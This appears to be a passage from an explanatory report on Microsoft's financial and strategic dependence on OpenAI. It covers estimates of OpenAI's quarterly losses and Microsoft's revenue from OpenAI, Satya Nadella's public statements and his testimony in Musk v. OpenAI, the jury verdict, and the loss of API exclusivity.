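Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* reports that Firoz Valliji, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, instead used a loss of $4.1 billion and a stake of 32.5 percent. The larger loss is before tax. Combining the two losses with the two ownership shares gives four possible estimates of OpenAI's loss.

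| Microsoft's loss from OpenAI | If its share was 27 percent | If its share was 32.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after tax | $11.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

The pre-tax figure is better because any tax Microsoft saves by deducting its OpenAI losses does not reduce OpenAI's own loss. The 32.5 percent share also seems more suitable, because Microsoft did not receive its 27 percent until the recapitalization, four weeks after the quarter ended. The $11.5 billion estimate therefore contains two errors that partly cancel out, since using the after-tax loss lowers it and using the later ownership share raises it.

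Even $12.6 billion is a rough estimate. Microsoft uses the hypothetical liquidation method because its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage of ownership. An investor with first claim on a company's assets, for example, could own 30 percent and record no loss as long as the remaining assets covered its claim. If Microsoft was already using this method in July–September 2025, neither percentage is the right one to divide by. OpenAI clearly lost billions that quarter, but Microsoft's accounts do not give the exact amount.

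### How much Microsoft depends on OpenAI

At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion in remaining performance obligations, according to Fortune (2026). These are contracted sales that Microsoft has not yet recognized as revenue. OpenAI's October 2025 promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services probably explains most of its share, which was about $281 billion. Microsoft's shares fell as much as 12 percent after the disclosure, which came alongside a 66 percent rise in capital spending and slightly slower Azure growth.

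This backlog is less secure than it looks. Microsoft says in its annual report that estimating it involves significant judgment, including about whether customers will renegotiate their contracts. OpenAI has done so repeatedly.

Microsoft first disclosed its revenue from OpenAI in its fiscal 2026 annual report. The amount was $24.1 billion, or about 7 percent of Microsoft's $331.8 billion total. It includes OpenAI's purchases, mainly of computing, and its revenue-share payments, and Microsoft does not separate the two. Microsoft published the figure because it now treats OpenAI as a related party, which requires such disclosures. Tom's Hardware had criticized Microsoft for not doing so the year before. The accounting researcher Olga Usvyatsky suggested that the change might be connected to OpenAI's plans to list its shares, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*.

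*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in July–September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, up from an average of $6 billion a quarter over the previous four quarters. OpenAI now brings in more than Xbox, more than search and advertising, and more than Windows licensing and Surface devices combined.

OpenAI also accounts for a good part of Microsoft's growth. Microsoft's revenue in that quarter was $14.6 billion higher than a year earlier. If OpenAI contributed no more than the $6 billion average a year earlier, it supplied at least $4 billion of the increase, or more than a quarter. Azure's revenue for the quarter was $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). OpenAI could account for up to 30 percent of that, though the percentage is lower if Microsoft books OpenAI's revenue-share payments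 outside Azure.

### Does OpenAI supply 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue?

Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI supplied more than half, and probably about 70 percent, of Microsoft's AI revenue in fiscal 2026. Microsoft has not published its AI revenue for the year. Nadella gave the closest figure in April 2026, when he told investors that the AI business had passed $37 billion in annualized revenue, up 123 percent, according to Microsoft's transcript of the call.

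To calculate OpenAI's share of the AI business's sales, Bloomberg first estimated those sales for the full fiscal year, a method Zitron quotes in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*. With growth of 123 percent, they would have been about $34 billion, of which OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 71 percent. Dividing $24.1 billion by the business's annualized rate of $37 billion gives a lower share, 65 percent. An annualized rate multiplies sales from a short recent period up to a full year, so in a fast-growing business it is higher than the past year's actual sales.

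The $34 billion figure is plausible. If the annualized rate was January–March sales multiplied by four, Microsoft sold $9.25 billion of AI services in that quarter. Growth of 123 percent a year is about 22 percent a quarter, and at that pace sales for fiscal 2026 total roughly $34 billion. If Microsoft instead multiplied March sales by twelve, the total is closer to $32 billion and OpenAI's share rises to 75 percent.

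The $24.1 billion is harder to interpret because it includes revenue-share payments that Microsoft may not count as AI revenue. OpenAI's share would fall below half only if more than $7 billion of these payments were left out. At the reported rate of 20 percent, that would require OpenAI to have had sales of over $35 billion during the year. This is unlikely, since its revenue had reached only about $10 billion a quarter by July–September 2026, according to The Next Web's November 2026 report *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that OpenAI's share was more than half. The estimate of 70 percent is reasonable but could be off by ten points or more.

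Either way, the percentage covers only what OpenAI pays Microsoft, not what Microsoft earns from other customers with OpenAI's models. Muppidi and Holmes estimate in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI’s Technology* that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI's technology and from OpenAI's spending was more than twice what Microsoft had invested. They also found that businesses bought more access to the models directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft, even while Microsoft was the only cloud company allowed to sell them. This suggests that API exclusivity had been worth less than it appeared.

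Microsoft has tried to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. It builds its own models, offers thousands of others on Azure and has invested $5 billion in Anthropic. Yet The Next Web reports that Jay Parikh, who runs one of Microsoft's engineering groups, told staff in the summer of 2026 to use an OpenAI model by default because it was better value. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology gives the company a financial reason to keep relying on it.

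### Whether OpenAI can afford to pay

In July–September 2026, Microsoft recorded about as much revenue from OpenAI as OpenAI received from all its customers, which was $10 billion. OpenAI also had to pay its staff and other computing suppliers, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. These figures imply that OpenAI's costs were about $21 billion and that Microsoft's bill made up nearly half of them.

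Microsoft records some revenue from OpenAI before OpenAI pays, in effect giving it some credit. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, or about three months of its average bill. Part of this may reflect the slower schedule for revenue-share payments agreed in October 2025.

OpenAI must cover the rest of the gap with investors' money. Critics often call such AI deals circular, meaning that a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. The description fit the 2019 investment but no longer fit well by fiscal 2026. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI that year, more than twice what it had paid into the company since 2019, and most of OpenAI's new capital was coming from other investors.

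Microsoft is still exposed if those investors lose confidence. OpenAI might then cut its Azure spending and leave much of its $250 billion commitment unused, and the value of Microsoft's stake would probably fall. Zitron, a longtime critic of AI spending, argues that Microsoft has little to show for more than $260 billion of capital spending since the start of 2022 except one customer that cannot keep paying its bills.

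This overstates the case, because the same spending supports Azure's other customers and Microsoft's own products. Microsoft also mentioned capacity constraints in its 2026 annual report, which suggests that it could rent at least some of OpenAI's capacity to other customers. But OpenAI would be most likely to cut back if demand for AI were weakening generally, when other customers would be harder to find.

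## What Nadella has said in public and under oath

Since 2023, Nadella has said that both companies gain from the partnership and that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI if it had to. After the contract loosened, he also said that Microsoft had chosen not to build all the computing OpenAI wanted. His interviews are weak evidence for these claims because he was also speaking to customers and shareholders, but they show which of Microsoft's rights he valued before he knew which it would give up.

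### Reassuring customers in 2023

Three days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Nadella told CNBC (2023) that Microsoft could innovate on its own but had chosen to partner with OpenAI. He told Bloomberg the same day that "surprises are bad." Jones (2023) took his remarks as a sign that Microsoft wanted a larger role in OpenAI's governance.

Nadella made his strongest statement on the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023). He said customers had no reason to worry even if OpenAI "disappeared tomorrow", because Microsoft had the IP rights, people, compute and data to carry on the work. He also described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", a phrase Musk's lawyers later used against him.

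Microsoft's license gave it the right to keep using the models it had, but it is more doubtful that it had the people. It was offering to hire OpenAI's staff that same week, and Nadella later said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor, according to GeekWire.

As a precaution, Microsoft then paid $650 million to bring in the team of the startup Inflection AI, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, links that deal to the shock of Altman's firing. Nadella continued to speak warmly of OpenAI in public, and in late 2024 he called it the Google of its era.

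### Why Microsoft did not build everything OpenAI wanted

Nadella and Altman appeared together on the investment podcast BG2 days after the October 2025 agreement. In the episode, *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, Nadella explained why Microsoft had let OpenAI buy compute elsewhere. He said Altman might ask for a data center of several gigawatts in one place, just for training. That made sense for OpenAI, but Azure needed capacity that could serve many customers in many countries, and Nadella did not want to fill it with a single generation of chips.

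He was blunter in Patel's *Satya Nadella*, a podcast interview from November 2025. He said Microsoft did not want to be "a hoster for one company", because any AI company that grew large enough would eventually run its own data centers. One of the interviewers, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, had forecast that Microsoft would have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, but had since cut that to about 9.5. He also expected Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size in this business, to overtake it by the end of 2027. Nadella did not dispute the numbers and wished Oracle well.

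The timing supports his claim that this was a choice. Dylan Patel says Microsoft began dropping data center sites in the second half of 2024, before the January 2025 terms gave OpenAI more freedom to leave. But Microsoft also misjudged demand. Nadella agreed on BG2 that Azure would have grown faster with more compute, and by then Microsoft was renting capacity from smaller companies such as Nebius and Lambda. Nadella blamed a shortage of powered buildings more than chips.

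Nadella's stated wish to avoid "a massive book of business with one customer" is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's new $250 billion Azure commitment. On BG2, he called Microsoft's backlog of contracted sales, excluding that commitment, "pretty diversified", but two months later OpenAI accounted for nearly half of the backlog.

### Exclusivity, IP rights and AGI

When asked on BG2 what the partnership was worth apart from the shares, Nadella first cited API exclusivity. He called it "the real strategic thing" because businesses that came to Azure for OpenAI's models would also buy storage and databases there. He also cited Microsoft's IP rights, which he compared to "having a frontier model for free" for seven years. He told Patel that these rights included OpenAI's chip designs.

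"Free" was an overstatement, because Microsoft still paid OpenAI a revenue share at the time. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft's Michael Wetter later put the company's total OpenAI-related spending by June 2026 at "upwards of $100 billion." That total includes data centers and hosting, for which Microsoft also earns revenue.

The BG2 interview also shows that the distinction between stateless and stateful products predates the Amazon deal of February 2026. In that October interview, Altman called the Azure-only APIs "stateless" and credited the word to Nadella.

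Nadella seems to have understood Azure's exclusivity more broadly than OpenAI did. When Dylan Patel asked him about a stateful product that OpenAI might build with a partner, he answered that "even that" would have to come to Azure. Patel then gave the example of OpenAI and Salesforce training a model together and running it on Amazon's cloud. Nadella said this too would have to run on Azure, with a few exceptions such as the US government. Three months later, OpenAI announced a stateful product that would run on Amazon's Bedrock. Nadella may have meant only that the underlying calls to the model had to run on Azure, as the companies said in February. If he meant the whole product, Microsoft had since given up some of its exclusivity.

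In June 2026, after API exclusivity had ended, Nadella described the partnership differently. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he called OpenAI a customer, a supplier and an IP partner until 2032, and said that Microsoft did well whenever OpenAI did. He also said that Microsoft was an operating company and that its investment was "more of an accident". The idea that IP rights matter more than exclusivity fits these remarks but not what he said in October 2025.

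Microsoft also stood to benefit financially if AGI came later, since a verified declaration would have ended some of its rights. Nadella said on an earnings call that October that nobody was close to AGI, according to BG2's host Brad Gerstner. Gerstner asked both men whether they expected to need the expert panel within two or three years. Neither answered directly, though both approved of having a process. Gerstner also described the panel as a jury that the two companies would select, and neither man corrected him.

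### Microsoft's own models and Anthropic's

Nadella has often argued that no customer should depend on one model. He told Patel that if a model company charged too much, a software maker could switch to another. In July 2026 he said "every model is substitutable". That is true for Microsoft only if it has good alternatives to OpenAI.

Microsoft's in-house MAI models were not yet a replacement for OpenAI's in late 2025. The latest text model ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Nadella said it had started at about 13th and that Microsoft had trained it on only about 15,000 Nvidia chips. He saw no point in devoting compute to duplicating models that Microsoft could already use. However, the October agreement had left Microsoft free to build what he called a "world-class superintelligence team".

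In June 2026 Microsoft released seven new MAI models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) presented them as a sign that Microsoft was now free to compete with OpenAI directly. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft had built them without distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Customers could therefore license them and train them further on their own data. But he added that Microsoft got some of the performance gains by distilling from OpenAI's models at the very end, which relies on a license that expires in 2032.

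Microsoft's use of Anthropic's models is stronger evidence that the company can replace OpenAI. Besides investing in Anthropic, Microsoft offers Claude models in GitHub Copilot and its office software. Competition pushed Microsoft to do this. Dylan Patel estimated that GitHub Copilot's share of the market for AI coding tools had fallen from nearly all of it to less than a quarter within a year. Nadella credited Anthropic with changing that market by releasing a model that could work through programming tasks as an agent.

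Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, shows that switching models is not always so simple. Microsoft launched it with Anthropic's technology. Nadella told Stratechery that his own version now mostly used OpenAI's GPT models and that every Microsoft product would offer a choice. Ben Thompson, who conducted the interview, later found that Microsoft's documentation still listed only Anthropic's models, so customers apparently could not yet switch as Nadella had. Still, Microsoft's use of Anthropic's models shows that it had found a second supplier.

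### The emails in Musk v. OpenAI

The trial of Musk's lawsuit opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and brought out a less polished account. Microsoft's executives wrote their emails to persuade one another, often years before the dispute, so the emails are better evidence of their motives than what they say on a podcast. But the exhibits are a partial record, and GeekWire notes that Musk's side selected many of them to support his case.

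Nadella's interest in OpenAI began when he noticed Amazon's cloud business among its donors. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, he asked colleagues, "Did we get called to participate?"

Nadella's colleagues were skeptical when Altman asked for a huge discount on compute. Sherwood News describes a thread from August 2017 to January 2018 in which Nadella, Hood and others debated the request. Altman valued the compute at about $300 million at list prices. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, answered that Microsoft would need more than $500 million in new revenue to justify the deal, according to Windows Central. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", but he also worried that it would go to Amazon and criticize Azure publicly.

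Nadella gave a milder account of this history on BG2. He said he thought OpenAI's Dota 2 competition had run on Azure, after which OpenAI "moved on to other things". He didn't mention that Microsoft had turned down the larger Dota project and lost it to Google. He did say that Bill Gates had been skeptical of the 2019 investment, and he testified in his deposition that Gates had wanted Microsoft "to just do our own".

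An April 2022 email, sent seven months before ChatGPT's release, shows that Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* IBM had built its personal computer in the 1980s but left the operating system to Microsoft, which became the more powerful company. Nadella was therefore worried about depending on OpenAI well before he told Swisher that Microsoft had everything it needed.

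Musk's lawyers also showed the jury a January 2023 memo from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, which gave a target return of $92 billion. That figure was the contractual maximum, so the memo shows only that the board was weighing the deal as an investment, which Nadella did not deny. The Next Web goes further and reads the memo as proof that profit was the deal's only purpose.

### Nadella's testimony

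Nadella testified on May 11, 2026. His testimony deserves more weight than his interviews because lying under oath is a crime and Musk's lawyer could challenge his answers. But he was speaking for a defendant, and he could answer only the questions that lawyers were allowed to ask. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred most questions to him about the attorneys general and restricted those about the 2025 recapitalization, because it took place after Musk sued. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes her as saying, "We are in mud right now." His testimony therefore covers how the companies built their partnership much better than how they loosened it.

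According to Quartz, Nadella said that Microsoft's funding had been commercial from the beginning, not charity, and that even the early discounts were meant to bring Azure publicity. Bloomberg reported that he called the partnership a "win-win" and said the investments had worked out "because we took the risk". Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports his argument that if the pie grew, the nonprofit would have more to spend on its mission.

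The nonprofit ended up with about a quarter of a very valuable company. But on cross-examination, Nadella said he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026, and he could not name any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. His answers suggest that the nonprofit's work had little to do with how Microsoft judged the partnership, though they do not prove that the nonprofit did nothing.

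Nadella said the board had never given him a clear reason for firing Altman, and he called the firing "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". He had wanted to stop Altman and Greg Brockman from starting or joining a rival company.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then confronted him with the "below them, above them" remark. Nadella answered that he had been talking about technology. The original interview supports that answer, since he immediately went on to discuss software tools and infrastructure. Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports his broader position that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company.

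His text messages from 2023 are more awkward. When Altman asked whether one possible director would be acceptable, Nadella replied, "No." Microsoft had a great deal of influence over the new board but did not have the final say. Altman went ahead with Larry Summers even after Smith had called him "too risky".

### The case against Microsoft and the verdict

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, meaning it had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders use a charity's assets for private profit. His lawyers relied on a March 2018 email in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. They also argued that Microsoft's approval rights amounted to control. Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company.

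Scott testified that the donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, and that he later learned Hoffman was investing in the for-profit company. Microsoft said it had relied on OpenAI's assurances in its contract that the partnership violated nobody's rights. Wetter said Microsoft's checks had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk" and that Microsoft had never refused OpenAI an approval. But Scott did not know whether anyone had checked specifically for compliance with nonprofit law.

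Nadella added that Musk had never contacted him to object. That may be true, but Nadella knew Musk was unhappy. Musk tweeted in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, and according to notes from a meeting the next month, Nadella told executives to consider Musk's perspective.

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The limit was three years, and jurors found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. They also cleared Microsoft of liability, Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports. The jurors answered questions only about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so they did not decide whether Musk's claims had merit. The judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict.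 Microsoft welcomed the decision "to dismiss these claims as untimely" in a statement quoted by Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Molo planned to argue that a continuing pattern of wrongdoing extends the deadline, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested this would be difficult, because the date the deadline passed was a question of fact and "substantial" evidence supported the jury's answer.

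### Did Microsoft lose its exclusivity or sell it?

Critics can argue that Microsoft gave up exclusivity because it had no good way to keep it. Dylan Patel told Nadella that Microsoft had created a major competitor in Oracle by refusing OpenAI's compute business. Microsoft's defenders can answer that it avoided a risk, because Oracle now has to finance data centers for a customer that loses billions of dollars a quarter, while Microsoft kept a large share of OpenAI's spending. Microsoft's pullback in 2024 makes this answer fairly convincing.

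The critics have a better case on API exclusivity. Nadella had called it the real strategic thing, but Microsoft gave it up within six months, soon after OpenAI's deal with Amazon. The Next Web argues that Microsoft acted voluntarily because it had alternatives. That is hard to believe, because Microsoft had considered disputing the Amazon deal two months earlier.

Microsoft got better payment terms in return for losing exclusivity. Thompson wrote in Stratechery that no longer paying OpenAI a revenue share would help Azure's managers feel better about the loss, though he expected OpenAI to focus on Amazon from then on.

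The price of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI is the best evidence for the sympathetic reading. During the 2025 talks, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. At the top of Morgan Stanley's range, the 32.5 percent stake set out in the September memorandum would have been worth about $58 billion. Microsoft's diluted stake was worth $135 billion when the deal closed. Morgan Stanley's estimate may have been partly a bargaining position, since a lower valuation would have turned Microsoft's old profit rights into a larger percentage of the company.
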